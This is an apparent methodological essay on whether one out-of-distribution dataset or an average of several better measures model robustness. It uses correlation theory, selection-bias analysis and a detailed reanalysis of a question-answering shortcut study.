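Cheating with separate settings for each test domain raised accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points. When the same settings had to be used for two test domains, the gain shrank by 24% to 53%, and with three, by 35% to 79%. Even small gains can affect rankings because the differences between methods are also small. In a ranking of ten training methods that Yu and colleagues reproduce, an extra 1.26 points would move the sixth method to third place.

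One recommendation is to test each trained model on several domains. This is closer to real use, where a model handles whatever data arrives with the same settings. The usual average over held-out domains doesn't test a single model this way, because each score comes from a different model, possibly with different settings.

### Is the plain average the best summary?

All this is good evidence against picking one OOD dataset arbitrarily. It is weaker evidence for the plain average, since a researcher with 15 scores could also weight some datasets more heavily or use only the few most informative ones. Wenzel and colleagues compared the average over held-out datasets with ID accuracy, but not with the best single dataset among those they averaged.

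Boglioni and colleagues had no independent measure of robustness, so their results show that MNLI and PAWS give conflicting results for OPT 30B, but not which dataset is the better guide. If PAWS is better because it removes shortcuts that still work on MNLI, averaging the two gives a worse measure than PAWS alone. But if each dataset captures a different part of robustness, the average is a reasonable compromise.

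Dehghani and colleagues point out that averaging with equal weights also rewards models that do fairly well on everything, and that a model with one very poor score may have no chance of winning. This suits someone who needs a general-purpose model, but many users need a model for one kind of data.

Recent work on smaller benchmarks is also inconclusive. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) tried to find a few datasets that would rank models in the same order as a whole collection. One of their methods starts with an unusual dataset and repeatedly adds the one least like those already chosen. On 112 time-series datasets, their best method needed only five to reach a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking. But no method reliably beat random selection on this measure for their 30 recommender-system datasets.

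A handful of varied datasets can sometimes replace a hundred, but Gusev and Zaytsev define the correct ranking as the one that orders models by their average rank over the full collection. By that standard, a dataset that ranked models by robustness more accurately than the average does would count as a poor choice.

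## When can one dataset beat the average in principle?

A single dataset can beat the average when both are judged against an independent criterion instead of the full collection's ranking. Whether it does depends on how well the datasets track that criterion and how closely they resemble each other.

Suppose a team has tested many models on *k* OOD datasets and also has a criterion score for each model, such as how little it relies on known shortcuts. The team first *standardises* the scores on each dataset: it subtracts the dataset's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the models' scores spread. Every dataset then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The team does the same with the criterion. Two numbers now describe the collection:

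- *v* is the average correlation between a dataset and the criterion.
- *r* is the average correlation between one dataset and another.

The correlation between the averaged scores and the criterion follows in three steps:

1. For standardised scores, covariance and correlation are the same thing. The covariance of the average with the criterion is the mean of the separate covariances, which is *v*.
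2. The sum of the *k* scores has a variance of *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*, because each dataset contributes 1 and each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs contributes *r* on average. Dividing the sum by *k* divides its variance by *k*², which leaves (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.
3. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the criterion's is 1. So the average correlates with the criterion at

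*v*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

A single dataset beats the average if its correlation with the criterion is higher than this. The datasets don't have to be equally good or equally similar, since *v* and *r* are means. The formula comes from research on human experts, where Robin Hogarth used it in 1978 to work out how many people to consult. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, report that the formula's main predictions held even where some of its assumptions failed.

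The table shows the result for five datasets that correlate with the criterion at 0.5 on average. The third column shows how weakly the other four would have to correlate with the criterion, on average, for one dataset to predict it as well as the average of all five.

| Correlation between datasets (*r*) | Correlation of the average with the criterion | Mean of the other four if one dataset draws level |
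|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

A dataset that correlates with the criterion at 0.6 would lose to the average in the first two rows and win in the third. (If the scores are jointly normal, meaning roughly bell-shaped, the three correlations in the middle column correspond to Kendall's taus of about 0.63, 0.45 and 0.35.)

### Why similarity matters so much

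Averaging over datasets cancels their quirks only to the extent that the quirks differ. Near-duplicate datasets have nearly all the same quirks, so the average of five is hardly a better proxy for robustness than any one of them, and a dataset with a small advantage can beat it. When the quirks are unrelated, a single dataset can beat the average only if it has very few.

Adding more datasets of the same kind can't raise the average's correlation above *v*/√*r*, the limit it approaches as *k* grows. If *v* and *r* are both 0.5, that limit is 0.71, so the average of a thousand of these datasets would still do worse than a single dataset with a correlation of 0.75.

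The *k* correlated datasets do only as well as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) uncorrelated ones, a number that can never exceed 1/*r*. In an example from Broomell and Budescu, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell, and their forecasts correlated with each other at 0.60 on average. By the formula, the 13 were equivalent to about 1.6 uncorrelated forecasters. Studies of experts in sports, economics and medicine have found correlations between 0.76 and 0.97, which leave even less to gain from asking several experts.

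OOD datasets can be as alike as these experts. Where accuracy on the line holds closely for every dataset, they all rank models much as ID accuracy does, and *r* is close to 1. Datasets that all measure robustness well also agree with each other, so a high *r* shows that averaging adds little, but not whether the datasets are good. For example, if *v* and *r* are both 0.9, averaging five datasets raises the correlation with the criterion only from 0.90 to 0.94, and any of the five would have been a good choice.

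### A mean of raw scores isn't an equal mix

The formula assumes standardised scores, while most published averages use raw ones. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes the plain arithmetic mean as the default in many prominent collections, including SuperGLUE. In a raw mean, each dataset affects the ranking in proportion to the spread of the models' scores on it. If scores differ by 30 points on one dataset and by 5 on the others, that dataset largely determines the ranking.

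The invented example below has three models and three datasets. For the mean rank, lower is better.

| Model | Dataset A | Dataset B | Dataset C | Raw mean | Mean rank | Standardised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 86 | 80 | 82.0 | 2.33 | −0.57 |
| Y | 50 | 91 | 85 | 75.3 | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Z | 70 | 90 | 84 | 81.3 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

Each method gives a different winner. X has the best raw mean despite coming last on two of the three datasets, because the standard deviation is 12.5 points on A and 2.2 on B and C, which gives A almost six times the weight of either of the others. Y has the best mean rank because each of its one-point leads over Z on B and C counts as much as its 20-point deficit on A. Z wins on standardised scores because it is close to the top on B and C and well ahead of Y on A, though it is never first.

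The uneven weights also affect how easily a developer can game the average. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* works out the easiest strategy, which is to train the model specifically for the datasets where it has most to gain and stop once the total gain is large enough. In the example, Y is 6.7 points behind X on the raw mean and needs 20 more points across the three datasets to catch up. It could gain all 20 on dataset A, so Y's developer could ignore the other two.

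*What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) argues for combining ranks instead of averaging raw scores. They simulated 20 systems with a known true order on 20 tasks, then reversed the order on some of the tasks. They measured the error in the final ranking on a scale where 0 is the true order and 1 is its exact reverse. With raw means, the error passed 0.75 after they had reversed two to five tasks, depending on how clearly the systems differed. With their best rank-based method, it passed 0.75 only after they had reversed ten or eleven.

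This slightly overstates the weakness of the mean, because in most versions of the simulation the gaps between systems were larger on the reversed tasks than on the others, and a raw mean gives tasks with larger gaps more weight. But a real OOD dataset can also have large gaps and a misleading order, and averaging raw scores doesn't protect against this.

Standardising keeps more information than ranking because, as *ScoringBench* (2026) points out, it preserves the size of the differences between models. *ScoringBench*, a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data, uses both methods. But standardised scores depend on which models are in the comparison. Adding one very weak model increases the spread of scores on any dataset where it fails, which shrinks the standardised differences between the other models there. Standardising and ranking also both give full weight to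 a dataset on which the models barely differ. If all the models score near chance, as the OPT models did on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, this magnifies what is mostly noise. In the example, if the small gaps on B and C were noise, it would have been right to give them little weight, as the raw mean does.

It is safer to remove such datasets before averaging. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, dropped yes-or-no benchmarks such as BoolQ because models tended to swing between mostly giving the more common answer and mostly giving the rarer one. It also kept CruxEval, a test of predicting a program's inputs or outputs, separate from the average because the scores were too noisy, even though the developers considered the skill important and distinctive.

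They decided what was too noisy using a measure from *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025). The signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the mean score. The noise is how much one model's score fluctuates over its last few training checkpoints, also relative to its mean. Heineman and colleagues tested whether the ratio of signal to noise identifies useful benchmarks. They used the scores of small models, which an earlier project had trained on 25 collections of text, to predict how larger models trained on the same collections would rank. The ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in how well benchmarks predicted these rankings, while signal or noise alone showed little relationship. They also found that some subsets of benchmarks predicted the rankings better than the full benchmarks, sometimes with fewer than half of the questions.

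A good ratio is evidence that a dataset ranks models consistently, but the dataset may still rank them by the wrong thing. The small and large models in this test were evaluated on the same benchmark, so a benchmark that rewarded a shortcut at both sizes would still have looked reliable.

### The best-looking dataset is partly lucky

So far we have assumed that *v*, *r* and each dataset's own correlation are known exactly. In practice, a team estimates them from a limited number of models, and picking the dataset with the highest estimated correlation introduces a bias.

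Suppose five datasets agree equally well with the criterion, but each one's measured agreement includes independent, normally distributed noise. On average, the highest measured agreement will exceed the true agreement by 1.16 standard deviations of the noise. This inflation grows with the number of candidates, from 0.56 standard deviations with two datasets to 1.54 with ten and 1.87 with twenty.

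If each of the five datasets has a true tau of 0.40 with the criterion, and the noise in the estimates has a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest estimate will be about 0.52. If the average of the five has a true tau of 0.48, the team will probably conclude that one dataset beats it and adopt a measure that is 0.08 worse. The estimate for the average is noisy too, but it isn't biased upwards, because the team didn't select the average for having the highest estimate.

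The bias is smaller if some datasets are much better than others, because the selected dataset is then more likely to be the best one. It is also smaller if the errors are positively correlated, as they tend to be when the same models are evaluated on every dataset. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the inflation for five equally good datasets falls from 1.16 to 0.82 standard deviations.

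A team can avoid the problem by using one group of models to choose the dataset and another to measure its agreement with the criterion. It can also choose the dataset for a stated reason before it has any results. Either way, the measured agreement is not the reason for the choice.

### How far can tau stray by chance?

The size of the noise depends mainly on the number of models. If two rankings of *n* models are unrelated and have no ties, Kendall's tau is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of

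√(2(2*n* + 5) / (9*n*(*n* − 1))).

Valz and McLeod, in *A tremendously simplified derivation of the variance of Kendall's τ*, obtain this by counting reversed pairs. They number the models by their place in one ranking and list them in the order of the other. For the model in position *j*, they count how many earlier models have a higher number. If the second ranking is random, this count is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to *j* − 1, and the counts are independent, so the variance of their total is *n*(*n* − 1)(2*n* + 5)/72. Tau is 1 minus 4/(*n*(*n* − 1)) times the total count, which gives the formula.

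The last column of this table combines the formula with selection luck to give the expected tau of the best of five datasets if none of them is related to the criterion and their errors are independent.

| Number of models | Standard deviation of tau | Expected best of five worthless datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The tau of 0.33 between the SQuAD and New York Times rankings of XLNet, SpanBERT, BERT-Large and BiDAF could easily be due to chance, because tau has a standard deviation of 0.49 for unrelated rankings of only four models.

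The formula is only a rough guide when the rankings are related, as rankings by two tests of the same ability usually are. The spread then depends on how strongly they are related and on how the scores are distributed. Long and Cliff (1997), in *Confidence intervals for Kendall's tau*, simulated samples of 10, 50 and 200 cases with true taus between 0 and 0.71. The best of the intervals they compared used a variance estimated from the sample.

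If several of the models are versions of one another, 20 models provide less evidence than 20 unrelated ones would. When you compare two datasets on the same models, their errors partly cancel, so the difference between their taus can be more reliable than the separate taus suggest. Resampling the models at random many times and recomputing the difference each time accounts for the fact that both datasets share the same models. The same applies when you compare one dataset with an average.

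### Averaging a chosen few

A team can also average over a few datasets. The formula applies to any subset, and a well-chosen small one can beat both a single dataset and the average over all of them.

Suppose four of five datasets are near-duplicates that correlate with each other at 0.9 and with the criterion at 0.5. The fifth correlates with each of them at 0.3 and with the criterion at 0.6. The average of all five correlates with the criterion at 0.61, barely better than the fifth dataset alone, because the near-duplicates get four fifths of the weight. Averaging the fifth dataset with just one of the four raises the correlation to 0.68.

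Some developers already remove near-duplicate benchmarks. *InfiX-V1* (2026), which presents a cheaper way to train large models, keeps one benchmark from each group whose scores correlate above 0.6. It also drops benchmarks that are both rarely reported and low-quality, which leaves 23.

*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) builds a small collection one benchmark at a time from 12 candidates. At each step, it multiplies how sharply a candidate separates the models by how much it adds to the benchmarks already chosen. The product is zero if the candidate scores all models alike or duplicates an earlier choice. Neither procedure compares the benchmarks with an independent criterion, so both can reduce *r* without raising *v*.

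The best-known test of the select-few strategy used human judges. In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) ranked people by past accuracy, averaged the estimates of the top few, and compared the result with the whole crowd's average and with the best individual. Across simulations and 90 existing datasets of laboratory estimates and economic forecasts, small crowds of about five knowledgeable judges were accurate under a wide range of conditions. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* (Fuqua School of Business) reports that when economists were ranked on the previous five quarters, the ten best beat the whole panel, and adding more forecasters made the average worse. Mannes and colleagues recommend averaging the top five as a rule of thumb.

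How the few are chosen matters. Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, compared ten methods on American and European economic forecasts, in 30 combinations of region, period, economic variable and forecasting horizon. When they ranked forecasters on the previous four quarters and averaged the best few, the mean squared error was on average 0.84 times that of the whole panel. With rankings based on all past quarters, it was 1.01 times, so selection did not help. These groups averaged only two or three members, though, fewer than Mannes and colleagues recommend.

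Their most accurate method started with the whole panel and repeatedly removed the person whose removal most improved the group's accuracy in the previous quarter. It kept about ten people, and their error was 0.74 times that of the whole panel. Unlike a simple ranking, this method accounts for how people's errors combine, so it can keep a mediocre forecaster whose mistakes offset everyone else's. Hogarth's formula similarly implies that adding experts who lower the average correlation can help more than adding those who are individually most accurate. But 0.74 is the best result of ten methods, so some of the improvement is probably due to luck.

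More elaborate weighting can reduce accuracy. One of the ten methods weighted forecasters by how much each had improved the panel's accuracy, then dropped the weakest contributors and recalculated. Its error was 1.22 times that of the whole panel, and its results varied widely. In theory, the best weights favour judges who are accurate and have little in common with the rest, but *getting more wisdom from the crowd* points out that these properties have to be estimated. With little data, errors in the estimates can reduce accuracy more than the better weights improve it. Averaging a few datasets equally avoids part of this risk, because the team only has to identify good datasets, not decide how much better each one is.

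Datasets are harder to select this way than economists. We can check an economist's forecast as soon as the official figures come out, so the track record grows every quarter. An OOD dataset has a track record only if someone has measured a criterion on earlier models, such as their reliance on known shortcuts. Even then, the dataset ranking may not hold for new models that rely on different shortcuts.

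## Did one dataset beat the average in question answering?

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues checked five question-answering datasets against an independent criterion in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (2025). They found that TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with passages from web searches, ranked models by robustness slightly better than an average did.

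TriviaQA's lead is fragile. The study's more reliable finding is that two of the five datasets were worse proxies for robustness than the plain SQuAD score.

### How the test worked

The study compared ten models. Five were among the most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, and the researchers trained the other five. They scored each model by exact match on SQuAD's validation questions, which served as the ID test, and on five OOD datasets used in earlier studies.

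The criterion was how little each model relied on five known shortcuts. The third column below gives the smallest and largest drops in accuracy among the ten models when each shortcut stopped working. The last column gives the test whose ranking of the models agreed best with the ranking for that shortcut, along with the Kendall's tau between the two rankings.

| Shortcut | What the model assumes | Drop in accuracy | Best-matching test |
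|---|---|---|---|
| Question-word distance | The answer is close to words from the question | 4.1–11.6% | AdversarialQA (0.82) |
| Entity match | The answer is the first name or place that fits the question word | 1.1–3.7% | NewsQA (0.54) |
| Keyword match | The question and answer share uncommon words | 0.2–3.6% | SQuAD (0.58) |
| Shared words | The answer contains words from the question | 0.1–1.5% | NewsQA (0.58) |
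| Answer length | The answer has a typical length, usually a few words | 10.2–16.8% | TriviaQA (0.29) |

The method for measuring the drops comes from Mikula and colleagues. For question-word distance, it works like this:

1. For every SQuAD validation question, count the words between the correct answer and the nearest word from the question.
2. Choose a cut-off and split the questions into a "near" group, where the shortcut helps, and a "far" group, where it doesn't. The researchers search for the cut-off that gives the largest gap in accuracy.
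3. Draw 800 questions at random from each group, score the model on them, and repeat 100 times. This gives a range of plausible scores for each group.
4. Take the gap between the bottom of the better group's range and the top of the worse group's range. If the ranges overlap, the gap is zero.

Suppose a model scores from 88 to 92 in the near group and from 79 to 83 in the far group. The measured gap is 5 points (88 minus 83), although the midpoints of the ranges are 9 points apart. The method is deliberately cautious, so the drops in the table are closer to minimums than to best estimates.

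Štefánik and colleagues ranked the ten models on each of the five shortcuts and used each model's average rank as their criterion. A low average rank means little reliance on shortcuts.

### The published ranking of datasets

The first two columns below are the study's own results. The last column, calculated here from the study's table of scores for the ten models, shows how many of the 45 model pairs each test ranks in the opposite order to the criterion.

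| Test | Tau with the criterion | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 4 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 5 |
| "Avg: OOD" | 0.76 | 5 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 5 |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 6 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 20 |

(Two models tie on the criterion, and a few tie on individual tests. The published values match a version of tau that adjusts for ties. A separate table in the study gives TriviaQA 0.87 and describes it as the same number, but the scores support 0.81.)

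Štefánik and colleagues conclude that averaging over many datasets, as Awadalla and colleagues did, does not necessarily measure robustness better than "an informed selection of a single OOD dataset". In these figures, TriviaQA is ahead of the average by one pair of models.

### What the ten models show

The study publishes every score behind its rankings, so anyone can check the comparison. In the model names, L means a large network and B means a smaller "base" one. RoBERTa-Dist is also base-sized.

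| Model | SQuAD | TriviaQA | AdversarialQA | NewsQA | SearchQA | Natural Questions | Average shortcut rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-L | 89.25 | 47.90 | 37.90 | 46.85 | 35.85 | 62.18 | 2.6 |
| RoBERTa-L | 87.87 | 45.22 | 33.80 | 46.90 | 19.05 | 58.36 | 3.0 |
| T5-L | 86.11 | 46.43 | 37.93 | 47.45 | 21.35 | 67.83 | 4.2 |
| DeBERTa3-L | 89.25 | 47.98 | 41.93 | 45.20 | 19.05 | 54.24 | 4.2 |
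| XLM-RoBERTa-L | 84.66 | 42.29 | 30.33 | 44.10 | 26.95 | 44.14 | 5.4 |
| RoBERTa-B (deepset) | 85.25 | 41.22 | 29.67 | 42.05 | 24.30 | 62.69 | 5.6 |
| RoBERTa-Dist | 86.19 | 41.65 | 29.87 | 44.10 | 26.75 | 64.64 | 6.4 |
| RoBERTa-B (own) | 84.77 | 39.98 | 25.77 | 42.15 | 16.20 | 62.82 | 6.6 |
| ELECTRA-B | 84.17 | 38.45 | 25.27 | 40.70 | 18.50 | 60.14 | 7.8 |
| BERT-B | 81.00 | 37.32 | 20.67 | 38.15 | 19.35 | 45.88 | 9.2 |

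The study's "OOD" average includes the SQuAD score. For ELECTRA-L, the five OOD scores average 46.1, but the study reports 53.3, the average of all six. The ranking behind the published tau of 0.76 has the same problem. It averages each model's ranks across the tests, and tau comes to 0.76 only if SQuAD is included.

Averaging the ranks over the five OOD datasets alone gives a tau of 0.72, with six pairs in the wrong order. Averaging the raw scores also gives 0.72. Standardising each dataset's scores before averaging gives 0.76, with five wrong pairs. TriviaQA therefore puts one or two fewer pairs in the wrong order than the OOD-only average, depending on how you average.

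Averaging only the three better datasets (TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA) doesn't improve on TriviaQA alone. Their raw average ranks the ten models in exactly the same order.

Averaging all five datasets does much better than choosing one arbitrarily. A researcher who picked one at random could expect a tau of 0.53 with the criterion, the mean across the five, and two of the five would have been serious mistakes. The average's tau is at most 0.09 lower than the best dataset's, and using the average doesn't require knowing in advance which dataset is best.

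### Which model comes first?

A team that wants to deploy the most robust model cares mainly about the top of the ranking. By the criterion, the best of the ten is ELECTRA-L, whose accuracy drops by 3.61% on average across the five shortcuts. TriviaQA and AdversarialQA both choose DeBERTa3-L, with an average drop of 4.07%. NewsQA and Natural Questions choose T5-L, with 4.65%, so a team relying on either would get a model whose drop is 29% larger than ELECTRA-L's. (The study says 23%, and that three of the five OOD datasets miss the best model. Its own scores show four.)

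ELECTRA-L ranks first on only one OOD dataset, SearchQA, where it leads by almost nine points. SearchQA is one of the two worst datasets for ranking the whole group.

ELECTRA-L also has the highest raw average across the five datasets, but only because of its large lead on SearchQA. Without SearchQA, T5-L has the highest average. ELECTRA-L still ranks first on the standardised average of all five, while T5-L ranks first when the ranks are averaged, which ignores the size of that lead.

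TriviaQA's miss is just as much a matter of luck, since it puts DeBERTa3-L only 0.08 points ahead of ELECTRA-L. T5-L and ELECTRA-L are even closer on AdversarialQA, at 37.93 and 37.90. TensorFlow's *adversarial_qa* page lists 3,000 validation questions, and on a set of that size the gap is one question. None of these datasets can reliably separate the best few models.

### How secure is TriviaQA's lead?

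If two rankings of ten models were unrelated, their tau would be within about 0.25 of zero roughly two thirds of the time. TriviaQA's tau of 0.81 is far outside that range, so it clearly tracks the criterion. It is much harder to tell whether TriviaQA does so better than the average, because when just RoBERTa-Dist is left out, TriviaQA and the raw five-dataset average each put three pairs of models in the wrong order.

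TriviaQA was also picked as the best of five candidates after the results were in, so its score is probably partly due to selection luck. The study doesn't give a reason, set beforehand, for expecting TriviaQA to be the best proxy. It is therefore stronger evidence that this collection contained a good single dataset than that informed selection works.

The choice of criterion matters even more. Averaging the ranks gives all five shortcuts equal weight, including shared words, where no model's accuracy drops by more than 1.5%. A fraction of a point on that shortcut can move a model several places. Averaging the sizes of the drops is a reasonable alternative, but answer length then dominates, accounting for 42% to 65% of each model's total.

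Answer length is the most doubtful of the five. Mikula and colleagues compared models with people, using three human annotators' answers to the same SQuAD questions. Answer length was the only one of the five for which people's accuracy also dropped considerably, probably because it's harder to decide exactly where a long answer begins and ends. Most models relied on answer length about as much as people did. A large drop on long answers is therefore only partly a sign of a shortcut, because those questions are also harder.

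The following table recomputes the taus for three versions of the criterion.

| Criterion | TriviaQA | SQuAD (ID) | Five OOD sets, average rank | Five OOD sets, raw average | Five OOD sets, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank on five shortcuts (the study's) | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Average drop on five shortcuts | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Average rank without answer length | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

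When the criterion is the average drop, TriviaQA ties with the standardised average and is barely ahead of the SQuAD score. If answer length is excluded, TriviaQA does worse than all three averages and SQuAD. This fits the earlier table of shortcuts, where answer length is the only shortcut for which TriviaQA has the highest tau, and only by a small margin (0.29 against 0.27 for SQuAD).

TriviaQA loses its lead when answer length is dropped, and a claim that one dataset beats the average should hold after a change like this. Still, the third row isn't clearly preferable to the first. Dropping answer length after seeing the results is as open to selection luck as picking TriviaQA was, and models may well use answer length as a shortcut to some extent.

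T5-L's average drop depends heavily on answer length. T5-L has the smallest drop of all ten models on question-word distance and fairly small drops on the next three shortcuts, but its 15.0% drop on answer length is the second largest. Without that shortcut, its disadvantage against ELECTRA-L in average drop falls from 29% to 17%. T5-L writes out its answer, while the other models mark a stretch of the passage, so exact match may penalize it especially heavily when the answer is long.

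### A criterion tied to SQuAD and to model size

The criterion is independent of the five OOD datasets but not of SQuAD accuracy, because the drops are measured on SQuAD questions. A model's SQuAD score is a weighted average of its accuracy on the questions a shortcut can solve and its accuracy on the questions it can't. If two models do equally well on the first group, the one with the higher SQuAD score must have the smaller drop, so some of the agreement between SQuAD accuracy and the criterion follows from arithmetic.

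Mikula and colleagues warn that a model can also reduce its drop by getting worse at the questions where the shortcut works. They recommend reporting its accuracy on the harder group next to the drop, which would show whether a small drop comes from real skill.

Model size also makes the good proxies look better at ranking models than they are. The five large models all rank above the five smaller ones on the criterion. Of the 45 possible pairs, 25 match a large model with a smaller one, and any test that ranks all the large models first, as TriviaQA and AdversarialQA do, orders those 25 correctly.

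Most teams looking for the most robust model would choose among the large ones. The five large models form ten pairs, one of which is tied on the criterion. Of the other nine, TriviaQA puts three in the wrong order, the raw five-dataset average two, and SQuAD one, with another tied. Nine pairs are too few to establish that SQuAD is the best guide for large models, but they do show that TriviaQA's high tau comes mostly from separating large models from small ones, which a team could do without any test.

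Štefánik and colleagues started with seven known shortcuts and kept the five that had a significant effect on most of their models. They name this narrow scope as the study's main limitation.

### Why did two datasets do so badly?

The gap between the three better datasets and the other two is much larger than the gap between TriviaQA and the average. Natural Questions puts 20 pairs in the wrong order and SearchQA 16, compared with 6 for SQuAD. Removing any one model still leaves Natural Questions with at least 14 of the remaining 36 pairs in the wrong order and SearchQA with at least 11, provided the criterion's order for the other models stays the same.

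Both datasets also have individual scores that look strange. Despite its name, RoBERTa-Dist is a smaller version of XLM-RoBERTa. It beats XLM-RoBERTa-L by more than 20 points on Natural Questions, but the two models score within 0.7 points of each other on the other four OOD datasets. The gap on Natural Questions probably doesn't reflect a general difference in how well the models understand questions.

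The tau of 0.09 for Natural Questions may be due to the version of the dataset. The link Štefánik and colleagues give for it leads to a collection for training search tools. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Natural Questions* describes this collection as pairs of a query and an answer, but the "answer" in its example is a whole encyclopedia paragraph with the reference numbers still in the text. An exact-match test compares the model's answer with a short correct one, and Štefánik and colleagues don't explain where they got the short answers. If they used this version, their result may not apply to the Natural Questions data in other studies.

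Some independent evidence suggests that Natural Questions scores can change a lot for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Mikula and colleagues tried to stop BERT-B from relying on six SQuAD shortcuts, one at a time, using several training methods. One of these, LearnedMixin, trains the model together with a second model built to use the shortcut, so that the first has to learn something else. It reduced shortcut reliance the most on average, but lowered F1 on Natural Questions by 6.4 to 21.4 points. TriviaQA scores changed much less, ranging from a fall of 4.1 points to a gain of 1.5. Part of the loss on Natural Questions may come from the model getting worse overall, because LearnedMixin often lowered accuracy on SQuAD too.

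Another method, confidence regularisation, teaches the model to be less sure of its answers to questions that the shortcut can solve. When Mikula and colleagues used it against question-word distance, the model's reliance on that shortcut rose by 1.1 points instead of falling. F1 rose by 7.5 points on Natural Questions and fell by 0.5 on TriviaQA, so only TriviaQA changed in the direction expected when reliance rises. But TriviaQA isn't dependable either. When they used the same method against word overlap between the question and the passage, reliance on that overlap rose by 0.9 points, yet the TriviaQA score rose by 1.4.

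SearchQA has a different oddity. Two of the models in the study are built from the same network, RoBERTa-B. The researchers downloaded one and trained the other. The downloaded model scores 8.1 points higher on SearchQA, but the two differ by at most 3.9 points on every other test. Four of the five downloaded models also take the top four places on SearchQA.

The study describes all ten models as trained only on SQuAD, but the names of the five downloaded ones include "squad2". This refers to SQuAD 2.0, a later version that adds questions the passage doesn't answer. The model page for deepset's *roberta-base-squad2*, the downloaded RoBERTa-B, confirms that its training data included such questions.

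Training on unanswerable questions could help on SearchQA, whose passages are much longer than SQuAD's. Models like these usually process a long passage in overlapping sections, most of which don't contain the answer, and this training may make them better at passing over those sections. If this is the reason, SearchQA is a poor proxy for shortcut reliance but still a reasonable test, because it measures a useful skill that the shortcut criterion doesn't cover.

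Štefánik and colleagues also compared the datasets' size, passage length and format to look for an explanation, and they suspect the format. SearchQA passages contain markers between search results, and the Natural Questions passages they used contain references, so a model's score may depend heavily on how well it handles these features. This is plausible, but the study can't test it with only two weak datasets.

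### A good test set can be a poor training set

Štefánik and colleagues tested whether the OOD datasets contain the same shortcuts as SQuAD. They trained RoBERTa-Large separately on each dataset, then measured how much it relied on shortcuts when answering SQuAD questions.

| Training dataset | Average drop of the trained model | Tau when used as a test |
|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.79% | 0.76 |
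| NewsQA | 3.09% | 0.75 |
| SQuAD | 3.17% | 0.70 |
| Natural Questions | 3.22% | 0.09 |
| TriviaQA | 15.28% | 0.81 |
| SearchQA | 16.21% | 0.25 |

(The ten-model comparison gives a SQuAD-trained RoBERTa-L a drop of 3.93%. The lower figure here probably averages over all seven shortcuts instead of five.)

A model can learn SQuAD's shortcuts without training on SQuAD. Even the models trained on AdversarialQA and NewsQA, which relied on shortcuts slightly less than the SQuAD-trained model, used three and four of the seven, respectively, to a significant degree. Mikula and colleagues found similar results in 2023. Training on TriviaQA increased reliance on every SQuAD shortcut they tested, while AdversarialQA was the only alternative that reduced reliance on all the shortcuts where the SQuAD model's performance dropped more than people's did.

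AdversarialQA's advantage makes sense, because Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues built it for *Beat the AI* from questions that a model had failed to answer. A model that uses a shortcut will probably answer correctly the questions that the shortcut can solve, so fewer of these end up in the dataset.

TriviaQA has the highest tau as a test, but surprisingly, the model trained on it had almost five times the drop of the one trained on SQuAD. The size of that difference may be partly an artefact of measuring relative drops. SQuAD is unfamiliar data for the TriviaQA-trained model, so the model's accuracy on it is probably lower, and losing the same number of points is a larger percentage of a lower score. For example, losing 9 points is a relative drop of 10% from an accuracy of 90%, but 15% from 60%.

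A dataset can be good for training and bad for testing, or the reverse. Models learn shortcuts from a training set if the shortcuts work often enough. A test set ranks models well if shortcut-prone models lose more points on it than others do, which requires only enough questions where the shortcuts fail. TriviaQA could have many questions where shortcuts work and many where they fail. Natural Questions shows the opposite combination, with an ordinary result as a training set and the worst as a test.

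So the dataset that produces the least shortcut-prone model when used for training isn't necessarily the best test set. In this study, choosing a test set by that criterion would have led to AdversarialQA, a reasonable choice, but it would also have ranked Natural Questions far above TriviaQA.

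## Does the benchmark most like your own problem beat the average?

The question-answering study compared finished models. A team with a new dataset faces an earlier decision, which is how to train its model in the first place. Researchers have published many training methods that are meant to stop a model from relying on shortcuts, and benchmarks that show how well each method works. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared three ways of using those benchmarks to choose a method:

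- Take the method with the best average over all the benchmarks.
- Take the method with the best average over the benchmarks that pass a validity check.
- Take the winner on the one valid benchmark most similar to the new dataset.

Using whatever won on the closest benchmark gave or tied for the best result on five of eight datasets. But choosing by the average over valid benchmarks gave higher accuracy overall, because the closest benchmark was a very poor guide for one dataset.

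### Why do the benchmarks disagree?

Waterbirds is a typical benchmark of this kind. A model has to tell landbirds from waterbirds in images made by pasting birds cut from photographs onto pictures of land or water. In the training data most waterbirds are on water, so a model can use the background as a shortcut. Each combination of bird type and background is a *group*. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land.

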